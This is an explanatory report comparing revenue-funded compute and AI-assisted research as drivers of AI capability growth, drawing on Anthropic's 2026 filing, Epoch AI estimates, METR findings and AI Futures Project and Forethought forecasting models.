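# Revenue-Funded Compute and AI-Accelerated Research as Drivers of AI Progress Before Full Automation

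## The two feedback loops and the period before full automation

A company that develops large AI models can use a good model to build a better one in two ways. In the revenue-compute loop, the company sells access to the model and spends the income on more compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. In the research loop, the model writes code and runs experiments for the company's researchers as they build its successor. Both are feedback loops because the successor sells better and helps the researchers more than the model before it.

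Both loops are already running. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls it self-evident that AI firms can afford more chips as their models improve, and the large developers all report using their own models in research. Nobody has settled which loop adds more to capability growth during partial automation, when AI does some of the work of AI research and people are still needed for the rest.

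The distinction between the two loops matters because different things would stop each one, and different data would show that it had stopped. A shortage of electricity or investors pulling back would slow the revenue-compute loop first, and outsiders could see this in company accounts and at construction sites. The research loop depends on how useful models are to researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that much of the evidence for this exists only inside the companies. They also stress that a company can redeploy an improved model into research "almost immediately", while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A government that tracked only chips could miss an acceleration in the research loop.

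### From sales to chips to the next model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a convenient worked example because it published a prospectus for its public share offering in autumn 2026.

The loop starts with customers. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, the small unit of text or code that a model reads and writes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. A customer who likes a new model can immediately use more of it, which increases the next bill. Weaker models can also slow sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes slower revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 largely to models that had lost ground to OpenAI's. The commentary also mentions customers' worries about data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but it is consistent with a delay of weeks to a few months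 between a change in model quality and a change in sales.

Revenue from sales then funds the company's budget. Because investors also lend money or buy shares based on expected revenue, a better model can enlarge the budget before customers have paid for it. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment has paid for most of what AI companies spend.

The slow step is turning the budget into working chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic linked its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. It has reserved other capacity for delivery between 2028 and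 2031.

A company can get compute sooner by paying more for it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, Anthropic signed a series of agreements between May and October 2026 for Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns, and expected the full capacity by December. It also rents compute at short notice, which usually costs more per unit. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links such purchases in the third quarter to the company's change from an operating profit to a loss.

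Once the chips are running, researchers use them for experiments and then for a final training run, which Chan and colleagues estimate can take three months or more. In total, one turn of the loop takes about fifteen months to two years by the ordinary route, and perhaps under a year if a company rents existing chips. These are rough estimates based on one company's figures. Developers also order chips ahead of demand. Anthropic bought much of the capacity it used in spring 2026 when its revenue was around a fourteenth as large, so the loop depends on forecast sales as much as on actual sales. A developer therefore risks keeping customers waiting if it underestimates demand, or paying for idle machines if it overestimates it.

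Money alone does not remove the other obstacles. Anthropic lists late power connections, lawsuits and chip shortages among its risks. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects ended by local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### From a better model to better algorithms

The research loop begins inside the company, where engineers give a new model coding tasks the day they get access to it, often before its public release. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, and that in some settings they are better than people at predicting which ideas will work. The same systems still fail at some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. How much these systems speed up research is disputed.

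Code and ideas must be tested in experiments before they count as progress. A researcher, or a model under supervision, trains small versions of a system with and without a proposed change and compares the results. This takes chips as well as time. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such slow processes limit overall progress.

The improvements that survive then go into a model. Changes to the basic training method can only be used in the next long training run, so a turn of the loop takes at least several months. Some improvements take effect sooner, because a company can repeatedly improve an existing model through post-training (the further training that follows the main run) and can start using a more efficient way of running a model on the chips it already has.

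So the research loop can complete several cycles while an order for chips is still in a supplier's queue, but its speed does not show how much each cycle adds. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model. They gave this assessment in an informal research note for METR, the AI evaluation organisation that employs them both, and it does not necessarily reflect METR's view.

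### The quantities involved

One measure for comparing the loops is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a result that took 300 chips last year takes 100 this year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

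Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with four times the training compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency has twelve times the effective compute. Experiment compute is the compute researchers use to test ideas, as opposed to the compute used for final training runs or serving customers. It makes up most of research spending. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts it at about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

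The usual measure of capability here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues find a slope across models equivalent to about 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a one percent change in another causes. If one percent more experiment compute speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.4 percent, the elasticity is 0.4. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop gain:

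$$\text{loop gain} = \varepsilon_1 \times \varepsilon_2 \times \cdots \times \varepsilon_n$$

To illustrate the research loop with invented numbers, suppose one percent more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, and one percent more capability speeds up the discovery of improvements by 0.3 percent. The loop gain is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Algorithms that are 10 percent better then produce improvements about 6 percent faster, but the base is 10 percent larger, so percentage growth slows. With a gain above one, percentage growth would speed up, and the company would have self-sustaining acceleration, meaning capability growth that speeds up without any growth in inputs from outside the loops. The threshold is exactly one only if earlier discoveries make later ones neither easier nor harder to find, and a second loop also changes it.

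### Why people's share of the work matters

Suppose AI makes half the work of a research project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project of 100 days now takes 5 days for the first half and 50 for the second, and the whole goes about 1.8 times faster:

$$\frac{1}{0.5/10 + 0.5} = \frac{1}{0.55} \approx 1.8$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even an infinitely fast AI would only double the speed of the project, because the 50 days of human work would remain. Widening AI's share of the work would help more. If the tenfold speed-up covered 90 percent of the work, research would go 5.3 times faster. The calculation slightly understates the gain, since researchers who can get code with little effort will change how they work and try more variants. But it explains why coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a company's software engineers, can differ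 widely from research uplift, the factor for AI research as a whole. People often confuse the two. If coding were half the work, a coding uplift of 10 would mean a research uplift of 1.8.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls its first milestone the Automated Coder. It is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone falls short of full automation in the same way, because people could still be choosing research directions and judging results.

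*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects several ways to mark the end of partial automation. The most useful comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who uses "adequacy" for the point when machines can first produce any output in a field without people, even if only with great effort. Until then, the work stops if the people are removed. Once a field reaches adequacy, more chips or more efficient models enlarge a workforce that can do every task. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if models of that ability needed no more compute than today's. During partial automation, most of those copies would be idle while a few thousand people did the tasks that still required them.

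Full automation does not guarantee an acceleration, though, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows. Self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, can also occur while people still do some of the research, as long as it does not depend on their number growing.

### Where the loops touch

Revenue pays for the compute used for final training runs, experiments, and AI research assistants. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues quote this figure but note that no company publishes the share itself. If the share started near zero, it may still be small.

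Customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Anthropic described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and wrote that customers wanted more than it could supply. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026. Moving a chip from research to serving customers brings in money for later chips but delays the experiment it would have run. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, adds that safety research also competes for the same supply.

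Research can also support the revenue loop. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, its September 2026 model, cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. When research makes a model cheaper to run, the same chips can serve more customers. An experiment that a model proposed and that ran on chips paid for by subscriptions belongs to both loops, so crediting its result to one of them requires a judgment.

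### Two senses of "contributes more"

One way to compare compute and algorithms is by their shares of today's growth in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. At those rates, compute accounts for 56 to 59 percent of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the two contributions add up. They also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for algorithmic efficiency, which would raise the share from algorithms to about 60 percent.

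Neither percentage measures how much a feedback loop contributes, because investors pay for part of the compute and people would produce much of the algorithmic progress without AI. If AI makes research 1.2 times as fast, and algorithmic progress speeds up by the same factor, a sixth of that progress is due to AI. On the threefold estimate, that is about 7 percent of all growth in effective compute.

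The other sense is a larger loop gain, which is hard to infer from the 7 percent share. That share depends on what AI assistance adds to research now, whereas the gain depends on how much more the next model would add. If the next model raises the research uplift from 1.2 to 1.21, the research loop is weak. If an equally large step in capability raises it to 1.5, the loop is much stronger, even though its share of growth just before the release was the same. Loop gain also leaves out speed. The revenue-compute loop could have the larger gain and still add less over the next year, because the chips that today's sales pay for have yet to arrive.

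## The case for revenue-funded compute as the larger force

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for this view in detail in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They were responding to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who in their reading expect AI to benefit the world mainly by speeding up science. They write about the whole economy rather than one company's budget, so applying their argument to the revenue-compute loop takes one more step.

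### Where the money would come from

Erdil and Barnett start by arguing that research has contributed little to past growth. US labour productivity rose by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this, or 20 percent, to private and public research together. About half came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment per worker, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They write that the way to create the most value is to "automate whatever is being paid the most money in the current economy".

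Companies also capture only part of the value of their research, because much of it goes to competitors and customers. This lowers what they would pay for an AI researcher. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect developers to earn more from systems that browse the web, use office software and do standard white-collar work than from "Nobel Laureate"-level reasoning models.

They expect research to be one of the later jobs that AI fully automates. An occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others require laboratory work, coordination with colleagues or long projects. An AI that could do all of this could already do most ordinary jobs.

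They predict that progress in the models over the coming years will "mainly be enabled by scaling compute infrastructure". With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would eventually be unable to run enough experiments. How soon depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. They cite a study which finds that labour and capital are hard to substitute for each other in US manufacturing. If substitution were equally hard in AI research, an acceleration on fixed chips would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

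If all these points are right, the revenue-compute loop can run for many years before AI takes over research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls the loop a flywheel.

The contribution of revenue-funded compute depends heavily on how long partial automation lasts. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. If one turn of the loop takes fifteen months to two years, as Anthropic's figures suggest, that leaves time for 10 to 16 turns. Erdil contrasts his view with that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thought AI might surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything within two to three years. That would leave time for one or two turns. Erdil has a commercial interest in broad automation, since he co-founded Mechanize, a startup that Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI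 is still 30 years away* describes as dedicated to fully automating work.

The 20 percent figure covers research in every industry. It helps predict who will buy AI, but not what improves AI models, which are themselves a product of research. The list of medical scientists' tasks is also a poor guide to AI research, which needs no wet laboratory. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons to expect early automation of AI research in particular. AI researchers earn high salaries, so replacing them is worth the cost of an expensive model. A few brilliant ideas can make up for many bad ones. AI companies also know the work well and own records of it that they can train models on.

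Sales in 2026 give each side some support. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) attributes the surge in demand particularly to coding and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on its own. Most of the value may well lie outside research, as Erdil and Barnett expect. But AI researchers also write code, so the first large market for AI labour has been for a skill that is also useful in AI research.

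### Compute's share of past growth

Growth accounting can test the claim that compute mainly drives progress, at least for the past. Take yearly growth of 4.5-fold in training compute, the middle of the range given earlier, and threefold in algorithmic efficiency:

$$\text{compute's share} = \frac{\ln 4.5}{\ln 4.5 + \ln 3} = \frac{1.50}{2.60} \approx 58\%$$

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers only pre-training, the main training run. The tenfold estimate, which lowers compute's share to 40 percent, is Ho's newer best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). It covers all of training, including post-training.

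Epoch AI's latest estimate of annual growth in training compute is slightly higher than 4.5-fold. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at fivefold since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The dashboard has no matching figure for algorithmic efficiency, and the table shows how much the result depends on that missing number.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Compute's share if compute grows 4.5× | Compute's share if compute grows 5× |
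|---|---|---|
| 2× (Ho, low end of 80% interval) | 68% | 70% |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate) | 58% | 59% |
| 10× (Ho, best guess) | 40% | 41% |
| 50× (Ho, high end of 80% interval) | 28% | 29% |

Compute contributes more than half only if it grows faster than algorithmic efficiency. Ho's interval allows for either answer.

The estimates vary so much because they rely on a small number of released models, and developers often do not disclose how much compute they used. Some researchers pick a level of capability and track how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Others fit a statistical model to compute, capability and time. The first method can give very high numbers, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That paper measures how little compute developers need to match a level that someone has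 already reached. Catching up can be easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one.

Ho doubts his own best guess of tenfold a year, because over the nearly six years between the models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 it would bring a millionfold gain, which he finds hard to attribute to better algorithms. He thinks that better training data explains much of the gain, and that some of it comes from a few older ideas that work better at larger scale and so depend on compute. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, so revenue can pay for part of what the table counts as algorithmic efficiency by buying data rather than chips.

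But compute can also grow without higher spending, because chips improve. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023. Roughly three-quarters of the growth in training compute therefore came from higher spending, and the rest from better chips. With compute growing fivefold a year, higher spending accounts for about 46 percent of the growth in effective compute using the threefold estimate of algorithmic efficiency gains, and about 32 percent using the tenfold estimate.

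These long-run averages may also overstate compute's recent role. Epoch AI still lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an article in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In February 2026 Ho wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year "without much training compute growth". If so, algorithms and data contributed far more in that year than their long-run share. The companies have published too little about training compute since 2024 for outsiders to check this.

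### What happens to time horizons if compute slows

Splitting growth in this way treats compute and algorithms as separate causes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead assumes that compute also determines how fast algorithms improve. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time.

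Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC) \qquad\qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *A* algorithmic efficiency, *C* training compute and *E* experiment compute. In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, λ is the elasticity of algorithmic progress to experiment compute, and β is how quickly further percentage gains become harder to find as algorithms improve.

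The derivation has three steps. Write *g* for a growth rate and γ for the elasticity of the time horizon to training compute. The first equation then gives

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

Next, dividing the second equation by *A* shows that algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If *A* grows too fast, the denominator catches up and progress slows. If it grows too slowly, progress speeds up. The rate settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$. At present growth rates this adjustment takes months. Finally, suppose training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, $g$:

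$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

OpenAI's compute for research and training and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. For the equation to hold, γ must also have been constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to check whether γ is constant. The models within each family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in size and training compute. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. After allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, a single slope for both families explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation, or 95 percent after also correcting for inefficient ratios of data to model size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training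 compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. The gains flattened somewhat at the top of the range, and the researchers do not consider the result decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them falls after the slowdown. If the flattening is real, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability rises from two years to seven.

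These forecasts are not evidence against a purely software-driven acceleration, because the model's assumptions rule one out. Experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress in the second equation, so even an AI that did the work of a million researchers would have no effect on that progress, and the research loop's gain is zero by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their model to the period before any such acceleration begins. The test on open models does not help to decide between the loops either, because it covers only the step from training compute to capability, which could look the same even if AI greatly sped up research.

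An appendix adds human researchers to the second equation. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. This version still leaves out AI researchers.

More recent data somewhat weaken the claim of proportionality. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Compute growth did not speed up to match. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, close to the older trend in training compute. The ECI and the time horizon are different measures, and OpenAI may have moved compute from serving customers to research. But the simplest explanation is that a new training method raised capabilities faster than compute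 alone would have.

### Whether revenue made compute grow

Even if compute was the larger contributor, better models may not have caused compute to grow. The four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Cunningham and colleagues cite goes back to 2010, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT only in 2022. For the early part of their data, Whitfill and colleagues had to use OpenAI's non-profit tax filings. Compute was already growing at about its present rate before the products had many paying customers, so sales cannot have started the trend.

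Supporters of the revenue view can reply that developers could afford the early growth without customers, but not the later growth. A budget of $1 million that grows 3.5-fold a year exceeds $22 billion after eight years. A donor can pay the first amount, but few organisations can pay the second without large sales or investors who expect them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $40 billion by August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. This defence is plausible, but it gives revenue the smaller role of sustaining an existing trend, which might not speed up when revenue growth does.

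Growth in compute spending has not sped up much so far, although revenue growth has. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. That gap is smaller than the gap in their revenue growth, which Todd puts at about tenfold a year for Anthropic and three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Long waits for new data centres may explain part of this, and investors' money further weakens the link between revenue and spending. Two companies are too few to measure how much revenue growth speeds up compute spending.

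A shortage of chips also limits what extra revenue can buy. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in 2026 and considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause, so part of their extra spending went toward higher prices. The two companies can still take chips from other buyers, since they had only about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. But if they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, a 20 percent share becomes about 80 percent within five years.

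Once the two companies have run out of chips to take from others, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry produces it. For it to keep growing fourfold a year, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. Erdil and Barnett expect broad automation to bring such growth eventually. If it has not begun by the time the companies reach that limit, the revenue-compute loop will slow even while their customers want more.

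## The case for AI-accelerated research as the larger force

A company that is short of chips can still run better algorithms on the ones it has. People who expect the research loop to contribute more than the revenue-compute loop start from this point. The AI Futures Project and the research group Forethought have each quantified the argument.

Supporters also argue that the gains compound, because as AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement in the models speeds up a larger part of the work. Chan and colleagues think this may set AI apart from older technologies with feedback loops, such as computer chips that help engineers design better chips. After full automation, they write, even the present pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the automated research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that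 much.

A further claim is that the research loop would matter more if compute growth slowed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, do expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. Suppose training compute grows twofold a year instead of 4.5-fold, while algorithmic efficiency keeps growing threefold. The share of growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms then rises from 42 to 61 percent, but total growth falls by about 30 percent. To restore the old rate, researchers would have to make algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast:

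$$\frac{\ln 4.5 + \ln 3 - \ln 2}{\ln 3} = \frac{1.91}{1.10} \approx 1.7$$

So a fairly modest research uplift could make up for a large slowdown in compute. But the calculation assumes that slower compute growth would not hold back algorithmic progress, even though researchers need chips to test their ideas.

### From coding uplift to the Automated Coder

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone. The AI Futures Project had previously based this forecast on METR's time horizons, but it is unclear which time horizon, if any, corresponds to the milestone. In August 2026 the project added a simpler method based on coding uplift.

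An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to the engineers' speed, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus 1. The forecasters assume that this gain grows exponentially. They then need only three numbers: the uplift now ($u_0$), the time the gain takes to double ($T$), and the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone ($u_{AC}$). The time left is

$$t = T \times \log_2\left(\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

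Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain (uplift minus 1). The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. This is close to his median of mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which came out before the new method.

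If the uplift is only 1.2 now, the gain has to grow from 0.2 to 19, or 95-fold. That takes about 6.6 doublings and 33 months, which moves the milestone to May 2029. Each halving of the starting gain delays the milestone by one doubling time. The table gives the months needed for several combinations of starting uplift and doubling time. The uplift of 4 is the average from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, and the 3.5-month doubling time is the AI Futures Project's calculation from Anthropic's surveys. The 10-month column doubles Kokotajlo's median.

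| Coding uplift now | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Gain doubles every 5 months | Gain doubles every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 66 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 27 |

The uplift at the milestone matters much less. Kokotajlo uses 20, while the group's full forecasting model gives a median of 32. He chose the lower number because companies can also use AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people, which the full model leaves out. Using 32 instead would add less than four months.

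### Why the gain might grow exponentially

The forecasters assume steady exponential growth in uplift because they consider it a reasonable default for many measures of AI and because it roughly matches their past estimates. Their full model also produces nearly exponential growth until shortly before the milestone, when growth speeds up.

Amdahl's law helps to explain this shape. Suppose AI does a share $f$ of the coding work in no time at all and people do the rest at their usual speed. The uplift is then $1/(1-f)$, so the gain is

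$$u - 1 = \frac{f}{1-f}$$

In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do, $f$, follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve. An uplift of 2 means that AI does half the coding work, and an uplift of 20 means that it does 95 percent. If the curve levels off at 100 percent, the gain, $f/(1-f)$, grows exactly exponentially. The forecasters set the ceiling above 100 percent because otherwise there would always be some important tasks that people do better. AI then reaches 100 percent on a definite date, and the gain grows faster than exponentially just before that date.

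A reader's comment under the post points out that a high uplift does not show that a company could do without its engineers. If people still do 5 percent of the work, the company may code 20 times faster, but it would produce nothing without them. Kokotajlo's figure of 20 is a guess about how high the uplift will be when AI can do the last of the engineers' tasks.

The forecasters themselves have doubts about the forecast. Eli Lifland notes that in their model, training data implicitly improve in proportion to algorithms. He suspects that modelling data separately would make the forecast a little later, at least if AI-generated data are a poor substitute. Brendan Halstead worries about unreliable or misaligned AI systems. The present trend already includes the time engineers lose to such problems, but it could slow if technical skill improves faster than reliability. He also finds the full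 model overconfident, and lowers its 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent. All the forecasts assume that companies and governments do not deliberately slow development.

Two other methods, one based on time horizons and one on revenue, give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the inputs for every method. They say they may have leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views.

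The uplift model also does not identify what causes the uplift to grow. Between 2025 and 2026, models became more useful to engineers because of better algorithms and more compute, so an extrapolation of that trend includes whatever the revenue-compute loop contributed. If compute growth slowed, the gain would probably take longer than five months to double, and the Automated Coder would arrive later.

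### Coding uplift, research uplift and survey bias

The model measures only coding, which is part of an AI company's work. If coding were half the work of research, as in the earlier illustration, a coding uplift of 2 would mean a research uplift of about 1.3. A coding uplift of 20 would raise that only to about 1.9, a further gain of 43 percent.

This objection is weaker if AI improves at more than coding, and models are also getting better at research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If AI also takes over choosing experiments, research uplift can rise well above 1.9. However, these results may not carry over to real research, where much of the judgement can't be checked quickly.

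The other objection concerns the surveys from which the AI Futures Project derived its doubling time. Anthropic employees put their coding uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and at 4 in April 2026. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the gain was growing more slowly.

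The forecasters accept that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that this distorts the doubling time only if the overestimate has been growing. That is correct if employees always inflate the gain by the same factor. For example, if they report three times the true gain, a reported uplift of 4 (a gain of 3) is really an uplift of 2 (a gain of 1). Correcting for this adds about eight months to a forecast that starts from 4 but doesn't change the doubling time. Kokotajlo has already made a correction of this size by starting from 2.

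His doubling time is harder to defend, because the two surveys are not comparable. The earlier figure is the median among the 30 employees who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, most heavily, while the later one is a geometric mean. Heavy users probably gain more than their colleagues, so the surveys may understate growth. But a few very high answers can pull a geometric mean above the median, which would overstate growth. If a comparable survey in September 2025 had given an uplift of 2, the doubling time would have been 4.4 months instead of two, before any correction for Mythos Preview.

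Newer evidence depends less on what engineers say about their own speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If both figures are right, AI assistance accounts for about 40 percent of Anthropic's present progress, much more than the 7 percent of growth in effective compute that a research uplift of 1.2 would explain.

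This is the best evidence so far that the research loop is already large, though it comes from one company and the 80 percent figure is a guess. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The data from public models alone could also fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by growth at the old rate. Continuing acceleration is the better explanation only if the scores of unreleased models are included. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how long the acceleration might last.

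The result surprised several forecasters. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone would arrive before 2029. A company at that milestone would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their forecast implies faster progress than Kokotajlo's August medians, but the method of calculation is the same for any values.

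### Returns to software research

The speedup in research could still fade if good ideas become harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that research might instead keep accelerating after full automation, even without more compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) extends their argument with simulations. "Software" here means everything except compute, including algorithms, data, post-training and the tools around a model.

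The argument depends on the returns to software research, $r$, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Forethought counts software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Once AI does all the research, doubling software therefore doubles the research workforce. If $r$ is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next improvement, and progress speeds up. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows, and if it is exactly 1, software keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

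The same threshold follows from the model's equations. Let $S$ be the level of software, $L$ the research labour and $E$ the experiment compute:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{1-\beta}\left(L^{\alpha}E^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\lambda} \qquad\qquad L \propto S$$

The first equation resembles the one Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithmic progress, except that research now needs labour as well as compute. The weight of labour is α. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers who work in parallel sometimes duplicate each other's efforts, and β again measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. After full automation, labour grows in proportion to software. Putting this into the first equation, holding $E$ constant and dividing by $S$ gives the growth rate of software:

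$$g_S \propto S^{\lambda\alpha-\beta} \qquad\qquad r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

Growth speeds up when the exponent is positive, which means when $r$ is greater than 1.

Forethought estimates $r$ by starting from historical data on computer vision and then making a series of adjustments.

| Step | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
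| Better training also makes models more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to design algorithms for (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
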